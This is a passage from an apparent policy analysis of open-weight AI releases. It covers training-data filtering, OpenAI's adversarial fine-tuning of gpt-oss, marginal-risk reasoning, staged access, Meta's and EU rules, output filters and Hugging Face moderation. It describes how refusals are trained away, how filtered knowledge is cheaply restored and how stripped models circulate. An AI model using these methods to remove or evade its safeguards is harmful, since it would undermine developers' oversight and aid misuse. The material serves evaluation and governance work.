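A model can use information it never learned if that information is in the prompt. To measure this, O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to help write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for one who had the abstract. The filtered models performed well when they were given the abstracts. A model with a search tool could find such text without the user's help.

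Circuit breakers helped here because they made the models bad at using the text even when it contained the answer. Combining them with data filtering therefore protected against more kinds of attack than either did alone. But none of the combinations withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can search for a paper can also read it, so the model may add little. This is true when the answer is in the abstract, but less so when the model can compare twenty papers and explain why an experiment went wrong. Data filtering keeps dangerous knowledge out of the model but leaves most of its ability to reason, which matters more as models get better at research. The company behind a closed model can decide which users may connect it to a specialist database, while someone with a private copy of an open-weight model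 can connect it to anything.

### Half measures at OpenAI

OpenAI filtered the training data for its gpt-oss models, with particular attention to hazardous biosecurity knowledge. According to OpenAI's *gpt oss*, the company reused filters it had built for GPT-4o and cut the amount of text from several biology datasets by about half.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested whether this had worked. They took the larger gpt-oss model and o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose training data had not been filtered in the same way, and trained both to stop refusing. The two then scored about the same on biology, so the filtering had apparently had little effect.

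Casper and colleagues cite this as a case where filtering was ineffective. The evidence is weaker than that suggests. The two models may have differed in other ways, and the comparison mainly tests the halving, when a model trained on half as many accounts of a fact can still learn it. Wallace and colleagues also saw a possible benefit, because if the extra biology did so little for o4-mini, an attacker who trains gpt-oss on more of it may not gain much quickly.

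### Subjects that are hard to cut out

Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering can build durable safeguards when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, but not when it targets general tendencies, such as toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because scientific facts are precise and a model learns them from a small share of its training documents, whereas it can be rude without any specific knowledge. Some models trained on less toxic text turned out to be easier to manipulate with certain prompts.

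Filtering is also difficult for narrow scientific topics. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, discusses biological models such as Evo 2, which learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of prose. Developers of these models filter out the sequences of dangerous pathogens, but Casper and colleagues cite this as a case where filtering does not last.

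Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, ran a larger test on protein models with up to 3 billion weights. Removing every viral protein from the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. But when the largest model predicted the effects of mutations, the only viral family with a clear loss in performance was the retroviruses, which include HIV, and the influenza family showed almost no loss. Fine-tuning the largest model on the missing sequences restored its overall performance on viral proteins and cost between $47 and $79.

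In cybersecurity, deciding what to remove is hard because a programmer fixing a flaw and a criminal exploiting it both need to know how it works. Removing that knowledge would also take it from defenders. Casper and colleagues treat the problem as unsolved. A developer could remove only the texts about hacking, but a model that can write code could still write malicious programs. Removing code as well would produce a model that few customers would buy.

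### Working out what was removed

A model may learn a subject that its developer thought had been removed from the training data, because some of the text remained. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) gives the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents, which could produce some basic French because a few of those documents quoted French phrases.

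Rathi and Radford propose removing individual words and passages, so that a developer can delete the dangerous sentences in an article and keep the rest. They tested this on medicine, as Glarou and Jaggi later did. For the same loss of medical ability, removing words and passages damaged the model's knowledge of biology less than removing whole documents. The method depends on accurate labels, though, and even a small increase in the error rate made it noticeably less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by deleting more, but this somewhat weakens the model's other abilities.

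Better labels do not help if the model can infer the missing knowledge from harmless text. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which language models pieced together general facts from scattered clues, and ask whether dangerous abilities could emerge in the same way. The results from the protein models are partial evidence that they could. Models that had seen no proteins labelled as viral evidently learned something about viruses from the proteins of other organisms, because they still got better at predicting the effects of viral mutations as they grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights. They improved about a third as much as unfiltered models, although this estimate is very uncertain.

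### Would a naive model notice misuse?

Kawin Ethayarajh warned in the FT report carried by The Irish Times that removing dangerous material could leave a model "naive" and unable to tell when someone was using it for malicious purposes. He also doubted that leaving out harmful data would by itself make a model well behaved.

Rathi and Radford's results partly answer him. Their filtered models could still tell medical text from other text almost as well as unfiltered ones. When they trained the models to refuse medical questions, the one whose training data had individual medical passages removed refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and did not start refusing ordinary requests. But the model whose data had whole medical documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

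But a model can recognize a subject more easily than a bad intention. Rathi and Radford think their models learned to separate familiar text from unfamiliar text, and the models were poor at distinguishing one branch of medicine from another. Such a model could refuse every question about an unfamiliar field, but it might not distinguish a student from a poisoner. Ethayarajh's objection is strongest when someone pastes dangerous text into the prompt, because the model can then help without recognizing what the text is for. However, the owner of a private copy could train even a model that had this knowledge to ignore signs of misuse.

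### Larger models

Data filtering has more effect on larger models, at least up to the sizes tested so far. When Rathi and Radford removed medical passages from the training data of their largest model, which had 1.8 billion weights, it predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the computing. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, also found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size, up to 5 billion weights. The gap widened among the protein models too, because the unfiltered ones improved faster as they grew.

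A small amount of training data can still close a wide gap. In Glarou and Jaggi's tests on a model with 1 billion weights, about 100,000 tokens of medical text, roughly the length of a novel, were enough to undo ordinary filtering. Their own method, DETER, raised that to about 2.1 million tokens, still only a shelf of books. Its advantage over ordinary filtering was only threefold in their smallest model but grew with model size. These figures are based on how well the model predicts medical articles, so part of the recovery may come from learning the articles' style.

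All these models are small; Kimi K3.1 Pro is more than 400 times the size of the largest. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few documents that the filter missed, or from a handful of examples in its prompt.

Roland and colleagues propose an alternative that lets a developer offer different versions of a model to different users. They add small modules to the model, one for each sensitive subject. Text on virology, for example, always trains the virology module but only sometimes trains the rest of the model, so most of the specialist knowledge collects in the module. Deleting the module gives roughly the same result as filtering. A company could publish the weights without the module and offer the full model to vetted laboratories. The reduced model resisted retraining about as well as a filtered one, but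 the test used only about half a million tokens. Roland and colleagues expect a better-equipped attacker to recover some of the ability.

### Which developers filter

Many open-weight developers filter their training data, though often not for knowledge about weapons. Black Forest Labs removes sexual material. NVIDIA's page for Google's Gemma 4 lists filtering for child sexual abuse material, sensitive data, quality and "safety", without explaining the last of these. OpenAI is more specific about its filtering for gpt-oss. For biological models, Maiwald and colleagues report that Evo 2's training data leaves out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and that ESM3-open's leaves out a large set of viral proteins. Thinking Machines Lab, which released the open-weight Inkling models in 2026, says in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) that it is still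 studying whether dangerous capabilities can be separated from general intelligence.

Outsiders have trouble judging this filtering because developers disclose little about it. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that no frontier developer had given precise details of what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result. Some developers have cited filtering as a reason they can safely release their weights, according to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), but without those details outsiders have little basis for trusting that claim. Shared filters would make comparison easier, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists them as a priority for both weapons and child abuse material.

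Secrecy also makes it harder to detect when filtering is used for censorship. *Position* (2026), a paper on how safety methods can serve censorship, points out that a keyword list can remove a historical event from a model's training data and a classifier can remove a viewpoint. Users could not easily restore what was missing, so the durability that makes data filtering attractive for virology would be a serious drawback in these cases.

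### The attacker it slows most

Data filtering does most to slow a person who can download a model, and perhaps fine-tune it, but doesn't know the dangerous subject. Removing the model's refusals will not help them much, because that doesn't add the missing knowledge. To add it, they would have to find the right texts and judge which were reliable, which takes some of the expertise they wanted from the model.

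A state weapons programme has specialists and its own data, so it can train the model on what is missing for very little money. Criminal hackers are unlikely to notice much difference, because developers leave in most of the knowledge relevant to hacking. Novices are held back only until someone with the right data retrains the model and posts the result. That person would be releasing dangerous knowledge as well as a model that no longer refuses harmful requests. Fewer people have the means to do that than to remove a model's refusals, and probably fewer would want to.

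## Testing and staged access before an irreversible release

After filtering the data and training the model to refuse harmful requests, a developer still has to decide whether to publish the weights. It can keep the model closed and open it later, but it can't undo publication, so it has to find the dangers beforehand. This is one reason even Brooks, who wants few restrictions, supports outside evaluation before release.

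### What an ordinary safety test misses

A developer can test a model by sending it harmful requests and counting the refusals. Wallace and colleagues argue that this approach has a key flaw, because it measures the model as released and an attacker will change it. They found that the released version of gpt-oss-120b scored about zero on a set of written questions about creating biological threats, because it refused to answer them. After OpenAI trained away the refusals and improved the model's performance in biology, it scored higher than the human experts.

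Tse and colleagues want developers to assess what a well-resourced group could get the model to do once it has the weights. They would also treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, since nobody can add safeguards later. They cite evidence that the gap between a model's dangerous abilities with and without its safeguards widens as models get larger, so tests of the unmodified model may become more misleading over time.

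*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes three main ways to measure those abilities: automated questions and tasks, probing by experts, and uplift trials, which compare people who have the model with people who don't. Uplift trials give the most direct answer. The paper calls the field methodologically immature and many of its assessments opaque.

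### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before releasing gpt-oss on 5 August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the larger of the two models as dangerous as it could. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had skilled engineers, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. They then carried out the attack themselves, using OpenAI's own training software.

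They relied mainly on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes successful attempts more likely. They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, and its refusals fell to nearly zero without harming its general ability. For biology, they trained it on specialist material and on searching the web, which had improved earlier models' scores. For cybersecurity, they had it practise on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

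Wallace and colleagues compared the results with o3, then one of OpenAI's best closed models, and with three leading open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" level of risk. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

The biology results were mixed. The table compares the tuned model with human experts, using baselines from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

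| Biology test | Human score | Tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions about creating biological threats | About 20% | Higher |
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 40% (average) | Higher |
| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on knowledge | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) | Between the two |
| Correcting errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% (median) | Lower |
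| Correcting errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Lower |

The tuned model was good at questions that a well-read person could answer and weaker at working out why an experiment had failed. It beat o3 by one point on hands-on knowledge but scored lower than o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, but on most tests at least one of the others scored nearly as well.

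The hacking practice achieved little. The original model had never refused these tests, so removing its refusals made no difference, and the tuned model's improvement on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error. Neither the tuned model nor o3 could complete any of five simulated break-ins unaided. Many failures came from problems that had little to do with hacking, such as wasting time or abandoning a promising approach too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching a downloaded program for flaws, but would probably attract attention on a live network.

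OpenAI gave two main reasons for releasing the model. Its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the tuned model did not reach High in either field. The company also judged that the release would not significantly advance the biological abilities of open-weight models, because existing ones were already close.

Three outside reviewers (the evaluation group METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang) examined the method and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 marked highly urgent. For example, it added a test of laboratory troubleshooting but declined to rerun every evaluation with software that picks the best of several attempts.

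Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated the worst case. Their training data was fairly small, their tools were basic, and they did not try restoring the biology that OpenAI had filtered out. They also didn't tune the rival open-weight models, which makes gpt-oss look relatively more dangerous than it was. The tests measured the model's answers, not what a novice could do with its help. Even so, they were much more demanding than counting refusals, and OpenAI published enough for others to criticize them.

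The scores themselves are now history and say little about current open-weight models, which are much better at hacking.

Few developers have reported similar tests. When Casper and colleagues wrote, they knew of only one frontier open-weight release, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning beforehand. Thinking Machines Lab has since reported such tests for Inkling and Inkling-Small. It trained versions of both to comply with harmful requests and found that they offered no help with hacking or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons beyond what existing open-weight models already offered. OpenAI also trained its model to become better at the dangerous tasks, which Thinking Machines Lab does not describe doing. For GLM-5.3, Z.ai published scores on two hacking benchmarks before it released the weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity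 Gains*. Anthropic's results for a version without refusals came only after the release.

### Marginal risk

OpenAI's second reason for releasing gpt-oss was an argument about marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and other sources already make possible. If *H*(*A*) is the harm to expect when the public has a set of tools *A*, the marginal risk of releasing a model *M* is

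*H*(*A* with *M* added) − *H*(*A*)

The answer depends on *A* as well as on the model. SecureBio compared the tuned gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528 and found that gpt-oss did somewhat better. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out while OpenAI was completing its assessment, and in its follow-up tests, they were competitive with the tuned model. These releases by two other companies lowered the marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss.

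Comparing a model with what is already available is a sensible way to judge a single release. If an equally capable model is already free to download, withholding another one deprives honest users and does little to hinder an attacker. The comparison also guards against blaming AI for help that a textbook or search engine would provide.

It is less clear whether *A* should include closed models. An attacker can sometimes trick a closed model into helping, so Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what such an attacker might obtain. But an attacker who uses the real service also risks a ban, which a comparison of ability alone leaves out. An open-weight model that is only as capable as a closed one can still add risk, because attackers can use it without supervision.

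A release can change more than the level of ability available. The larger gpt-oss model fits on a single 80-gigabyte processor, and the smaller one runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. More people can use these models than one that needs a rack of servers, even if the scores are the same. Thinking Machines Lab says it considered whether Inkling's ease of access and customization would make harmful abilities easier to use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says attackers may be able to study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. Comparing the models' scores wouldn't reveal that risk.

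### How small steps add up

Several releases can each pass a marginal-risk test and together produce a large increase in risk. Suppose models become unacceptably dangerous at 100 points on some scale, the best open-weight model scores 60, and developers consider a gain of five points negligible. After eight such gains, the best model scores 100, even though each release passed the test.

Wallace and colleagues gave this warning about their own argument, and said that developers should also consider absolute risk. In the example, a developer would ask how close its model is to 100, regardless of how its rivals score. But a developer who stops at 95 gives up a product, and a less cautious competitor may release a similar model a month later. An absolute limit works much better if all the leading developers observe it.

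Tse and colleagues also want developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend has changed what is safe to release. But they recommend lighter testing for models well below the closed frontier, and that frontier keeps advancing. A model that would have needed the most intensive tests in 2025 could qualify for the lightest a year or two later, even though it is no safer.

One release can also make the next easier to build. Thinking Machines Lab used data generated by existing open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in the final phase of training Inkling, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). This is a normal way to build a model, but a comparison of abilities on release day won't capture how a release helps later ones.

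A developer also can't test a model with tools that don't exist yet. Someone may later find a better way to fine-tune it, connect it to a specialist database or write software that lets it work on a problem for days. Casper and colleagues warn that fairly simple changes can raise a model's abilities well above those its developer advertised. Tse and colleagues recommend repeating the relevant tests after any material change in a model's tools or training. That is good advice for a new version, but once weights are public, a bad result can only warn defenders.

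The danger of releasing a model can also fall as defences improve. Thinking Machines Lab points out that a model held back today may become safe to release later.

### Opening access in stages

With staged access, a developer gradually lets more people use a model before releasing its weights. A few trusted testers might use it first, then the public, both through a service the developer controls. At each stage, the developer can watch for misuse and still decide not to release the weights.

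Thinking Machines Lab suggests another intermediate stage, in which customers fine-tune the model on the developer's computers without receiving the weights. It sells such a service, called Tinker. Customers get much of the benefit of an open-weight model while the developer keeps control. Casper and colleagues observe that a developer using this stage as a trial run before releasing the weights may not want to restrict what people train on, because it wants to see realistic misuse first.

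Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 is the most prominent recent example. During the two-week delay, only selected security partners had access under a tiered programme, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai also published a ledger of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source software projects, as eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, to the best of his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified a delay on safety grounds before. (Concordia later wrote its risk framework with Z.ai, so it is not a detached observer.)

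The two-week delay gave defenders only a short head start. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish the details, and users then need time to install the fix. After the delay, the model's refusals still could not withstand Anthropic's edit. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their most capable hacking models behind registration indefinitely, whereas Z.ai's restrictions ended when it published the weights.

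Staged access can miss the most dangerous users. A careful criminal has no reason to misuse a monitored service if the weights will be public in a fortnight, so a trial period without detected misuse is weak evidence of safety. Staged access is better for finding accidental problems and giving defenders time to prepare. Thinking Machines Lab says it has not yet settled what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next. Without such a rule, developers can easily move ahead on schedule without deciding whether the evidence supports it.

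A developer can also give the weights to approved users, but this is much riskier than giving them access to a service, because one leak is enough to make the weights public. Meta released the first Llama model this way in February 2023, and somebody posted the files online within about a week.

Tse and colleagues combine testing and staged access in a system of three zones. Developers may fully release a green-zone model, whose risk must be acceptable even after malicious fine-tuning. They restrict or stage the release of yellow-zone models and suspend the release of red-zone models. The green-zone condition is the most useful part because it prevents developers from relying on refusals that fine-tuning can remove.

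### Split models and locked hardware

Some proposals would let people hold most of a model without being able to run it on their own. In a split model, the user's machine does part of the computation and the developer's server does the rest, so the developer can refuse to do its part for someone who misuses the model.

The main drawback is speed, because a language model produces text one token at a time and each token requires an exchange with the server. If an exchange takes a twentieth of a second, communication alone adds 30 seconds to a 600-token answer. The user also needs a connection and has to trust the developer to keep the server running, so the model loses two of the advantages of open weights.

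Attackers may also be able to reconstruct the hidden part or train a replacement. Casper and colleagues report that small hidden portions of small models are easy to reconstruct, but that little is known about how the difficulty changes with the size of the model or the share that is hidden. Most research on split models has had other aims, such as running large models on small devices or keeping users' data private.

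*Gradient Immunity* (2026) describes a related design, in which users can train most of the weights but the provider freezes, encrypts or otherwise protects a small safety-critical part. The study considers only attackers who train the exposed weights. It excludes those who delete, bypass or replace the protected part, on the grounds that this would require substantially more resources. That may be true, but a determined attacker would consider those options.

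With hardware locking, a model runs only on certified, secure chips. Casper and colleagues expect this to suit niche uses at best, because the equipment is specialized and smaller organisations may not be able to afford it. Another possibility, homomorphic encryption, lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decoding them. The developer would publish an encrypted model, and only the developer could encrypt the inputs. Current systems can handle only models with tens of millions of weights, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is roughly 100,000 times larger.

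Casper and colleagues treat all of these as possible steps towards an open release, and a split model might be useful as one. But the protection ends if the developer later publishes the remaining weights.

### Meta's thresholds

A developer can also commit in advance to which test results would stop a release. Meta's rules are especially relevant because the company publishes some models openly and keeps others closed.

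The earlier version of the rules (Meta, 2025) had three risk levels. A model was at the critical level if it would "uniquely enable" a scenario that could lead to catastrophe and Meta could not reduce the risk. Meta would stop developing such a model. A model at the high level would give significant help towards such a scenario, and Meta would not release it. Meta could release a model at the moderate level.

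The current version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, still rates models as critical, high, or moderate or lower, but the test is now whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a dangerous scenario. If it would, Meta says it will develop or deploy the model only after defining, implementing and validating safeguards. The framework covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and, for the first time, loss of control over AI.

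The change of wording matters for open-weight models. The old test for the critical level had marginal risk built into it, because a model can hardly "uniquely enable" an attack if a rival's model would do just as well. The new test can be met by a model that contributes substantially to an attack even if others could too, so on paper it is less vulnerable to the problem of small steps.

Meta says it sets the risk level by testing a version of the model without safety measures, and that it tries to draw out the model's full abilities with the tools available in the planned deployment. The release decision then depends heavily on which safeguards Meta accepts as validated. A filter on Meta's own service could be a good reason to offer a closed model, but it should carry no weight in a decision to publish the model's weights.

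The decision rests with Meta's chief AI officer or its director of alignment and risk, and outsiders can judge it only by what Meta publishes. Özcan and colleagues found in July 2025 that Meta had released its most advanced open-weight models yet without any public assessment against its own framework, which did not then commit it to publish one. Meta now promises a report for every frontier release, open or closed, with the test results and the reasons for the decision, although it may redact trade secrets. It also promises to update the report if a model's situation changes materially, and gives a move from closed to open release as an example. Muse Spark would be a good test of that promise. Meta said in August 2026 that it planned to release the weights of a version of this more advanced model, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026).

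### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets binding duties for any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Providers must document their models, give information to the businesses that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and architecture public, are exempt from only the first two duties.

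The exemption ends if the model poses systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the European Commission can designate other models. The provider must then evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing. It must also reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. It doesn't need a licence from the Commission before release. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Özcan and colleagues note that the code acknowledges that open-weight models are hard to monitor after release and emphasises safeguards and documentation beforehand.

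The computing threshold is a rough guide to danger. OpenAI used 2.1 million processor-hours to train gpt-oss-120b. At about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, close to the chip's rated speed for ordinary training, that is roughly 7.5 × 10²⁴ calculations, and the actual total would be lower because real training runs more slowly. So gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model with the most thorough published worst-case test, would probably have fallen below the threshold.

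People who modify a model can also take on duties. Tse and colleagues explain that someone becomes the provider if their changes significantly alter the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. This rule makes sense for a company that sells an adapted model, but it will rarely help against an anonymous person who posts a version with its refusals removed.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand information, test a model itself, require a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall order can't retrieve private copies of an open-weight model. The power to fine a company that skipped its tests may do more good, because it gives other companies a reason to run theirs.

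The United States has taken a lighter approach. In a July 2024 report, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the agency that received Stability AI's filing, advised the government not to restrict open-weight models for the time being because there was too little evidence to justify it. It recommended that the government monitor the models by collecting evidence on their risks, and be ready to act if those risks grew. President Biden had requested the report in a 2023 executive order, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found that no enforceable federal framework specifically governed the development or release of open-weight models. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published the same month, encouraged open models and left the decision to release them with developers.

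CAISI now does some of the monitoring the NTIA wanted, and has tested several Chinese open-weight models. Its assessment of GLM-5.2 came a month after the model's release, which was too late to affect Z.ai's decision to publish the weights, though it could still help defenders and buyers.

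## Filters, model hosts and computing providers after release

After publishing a model's weights, a developer has little control over how people use them, but some other companies can still limit misuse. Deployers can put filters around the model, hosts can refuse to distribute altered versions, and computing providers can turn away customers who misuse it. None of these measures can stop someone who already has a copy and a machine to run it on, so their value depends on how many misusers are in that position.

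### How a filter decides

The filters that deployers put around text models are mostly classifiers, often small language models trained on examples of harmful and harmless conversations. When a request arrives, the deployer's software passes it to the filter along with a list of forbidden categories, such as weapons or fraud. The filter returns the probability that the request belongs to one of them. If that probability exceeds a threshold, the software blocks the request before it reaches the main model. Otherwise the main model answers, and the filter checks the request and answer together before the user sees the answer, because a harmless-looking request can produce a harmful answer.

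Deployers can choose from several free filters. Meta's Llama Guard is one of the oldest, and Google's ShieldGemma, IBM's Granite Guardian and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard work in much the same way. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, the deployer writes the rules in ordinary prose and the filter checks whether a text breaks them, so changing a rule doesn't require retraining. A deployer can also use a closed moderation service such as Mistral's, as François, Péran and colleagues note in *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025). But that means sending users' messages to another company, which some customers chose open weights to avoid.

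A filter can miss harmful text or flag harmless text. In its 2024 model card for Llama Guard 3, Meta reports a false alarm rate of 4 per cent on its own English test. Because harmful requests are rare, even a rate this low can mean that most flagged requests are harmless. Suppose a chatbot receives 100,000 requests a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter catches 90 of those and wrongly flags 4 per cent of the rest. It will flag 4,086 requests, of which 3,996 are harmless. The deployer can raise the threshold for flagging, but the filter will then miss more harmful requests. The deployer may do better to have a slower, more capable model review the flagged requests, which takes far less computing than having that model read all 100,000.

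Accuracy figures also depend on what the test contains. François and colleagues, reporting on a 2024 meeting of more than 45 specialists, found a shortage of multilingual tests and of tests that go beyond text. They also found that AI agents have limited defences against attacks that combine several harmless-looking parts. A filter that judges one message at a time is likely to miss such attacks.

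### Deployers who want a filter

Most closed services come with filters already running, whereas someone who builds on an open-weight model has to find, install and maintain them. François and colleagues report that the available tools duplicate one another and often don't work together, which adds to the cost. They say that concern for reputation is often a key reason for deployers to make the effort where the law is unsettled. Unlike a bank, an anonymous chatbot site may have no reputation to protect and so may lack this incentive.

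Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of an April 2024 workshop with GitHub, distinguishes reckless use of a model from deliberate misuse. Filters help most against reckless use. If a firm's fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals without anyone noticing, a free filter limits the damage. A regulator or a large customer can also require the firm to use one.

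Someone who runs a private copy can leave the filter out, even if the developer ships it with the model and the licence requires it. Training the model to do the filter's job would be the same as refusal training.

### What Hugging Face took down

Hosts can affect many more people, because most users get their models from a few platforms. Hugging Face had 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November 2026, according to Faisal's *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (2026). Stokel-Walker's July figure in Transformer was more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. That is only about 0.2 per cent of the Hugging Face total, but it leaves out any altered models that their uploaders didn't label.

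Hugging Face's rules cover some of what these models can do. The policy, as reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to generate malicious code. Hugging Face can remove or disable a model that breaks the rules and close the uploader's account. The policy is dated April 2025, more than a year before GLM-5.3 came out. ConductAtlas began tracking it in August 2026 and had recorded no change by late October.

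In early October, Hugging Face took down a model that its uploader had marketed for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still had several other models on the platform, including another altered version of the same original model. Users had to accept conditions before downloading that one. Other uploaders still offered models they described as built for offensive security work. Hugging Face did not respond when Transformer asked why it had removed one such model and not the others.

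It is hard to infer a rule from this. If Hugging Face removes models that uploaders advertise for attacks, it missed some obvious ones. It may act only when someone complains. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, any user can report a repository by giving a reason, and the report opens a public discussion. That is a reasonable way to find a few flagrant cases, but the people who download these models are unlikely to report them. Nvidia, which has bought Hugging Face and signed the industry letter against restricting open weights, may now have to set any clearer rule.

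### Unrestricted, or built for attacks

A model without refusals has legitimate users as well as criminal ones. The maker of a model built for attacks does more than remove refusals, for example by training it on attack techniques or packaging it with tools for breaking into systems. Hugging Face's policy depends on whether a model was "designed" for hacking, and removing refusals doesn't by itself show that it was.

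A host can't tell from the weights what a model was made for, so it has to infer the purpose from other evidence. The uploader's description is the easiest evidence to check, but it is also the easiest to change. If a host removes every model labelled for attacks, uploaders will soon label such models "for research" instead.

GitHub, the code-sharing platform, considers a project's configuration, marketing, documentation, links to other sites and the help its maintainers give users, as well as its label. An uploader would find all of that harder to disguise than a label alone. But GitHub wrote this test for AI projects that produce sexual abuse material or violent extremist propaganda, and its rules on hacking are more permissive. It bans the use of its platform in direct support of unlawful attacks, such as delivering malware to victims, but allows code with both harmful and legitimate uses,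 including working exploits, and assumes that people post it with good intentions. In rare cases of very widespread abuse, it may restrict access to the code, usually by requiring users to log in, and it tries to make the restriction temporary.

GitHub's *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* (2024) explains that security researchers learn a great deal from reading code that generates exploits, and use it to build tools that detect malware. François and colleagues cite CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which described a general consensus among specialists that publishing security tools helps defenders more than it helps attackers.

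The argument is weaker for models, because people can learn from reading code but mostly download models to run them. Platforms already treat those two activities differently. GitHub regards npm, a registry of JavaScript packages, as a place for installing and running code, not for research. PyPI's *Acceptable Use Policy* describes that registry of Python packages the same way, and its ban extends to security content with legitimate research uses. An altered model is more like an installable package than a published exploit, although some researchers do study the weights themselves.

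Hugging Face could also judge models by what they could be used to do rather than by what their makers intended. It already does this for child sexual exploitation and pro-terror material, requiring uploaders to minimize the risk that anyone could use their content to generate either. But applied to malware, the same standard would cover a great many ordinary coding models. It would also hurt defenders, as Hugging Face found when guardrails on American models hampered its response to the break-in of summer 2026.

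A login or an identity check would be a sensible compromise for models that uploaders present as tools for attack. Legitimate security firms could still get them. Anyone can accept the existing click-through conditions, so they don't restrict access.

### Screening three million models

When Hugging Face revised its content policy in June 2023, it acknowledged in *Announcing our new Community Policy* that models are harder to moderate than static content. A moderator can judge a picture by looking at it, but a model's output depends on what people ask it, and the uploader may have changed the model in ways its description doesn't mention.

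Hugging Face's automated scans protect the person who downloads a model, but they don't test whether that person could use it to harm someone else. eSafety's *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, explains that the platform works with Protect AI to scan models for malicious code, and that users can see the results before they download. The scanning is incomplete even for this easier task. Faisal describes a researcher's scan of every public model on the platform, which found five that carried a hidden Windows trojan or similar tampering. Users had downloaded them 2,428 times before Hugging Face disabled them.

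The host has to run a model to find out whether it refuses harmful requests. If that took ten minutes of processor time per model, testing 3.27 million models would take about 546,000 hours, or roughly 23 days on a thousand processors. A company owned by Nvidia could afford that, though the largest models each need many processors and new models arrive all the time.

Interpreting the results would be harder. Developers often publish models without refusal training so that others can build on them, and a refusal test would flag these along with the deliberately altered ones. It would also give the same result for a weak old model and one that can write a working exploit.

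It makes more sense for a host to concentrate on copies of the few original models capable enough at hacking to cause serious concern than to screen everything equally. Many uploaders name the original, and statistical tests that detect whether one model descends from another could help find copies whose uploaders don't. An altered copy of GLM-5.3, for example, deserves a reviewer's time more than an altered copy of a small model from 2023. Hugging Face could do this because, according to ConductAtlas, it can restrict models case by case even if they fall outside the listed categories. However, the policy doesn't define the criteria for doing so, which gives uploaders little idea of what to expect.

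### What a takedown achieves

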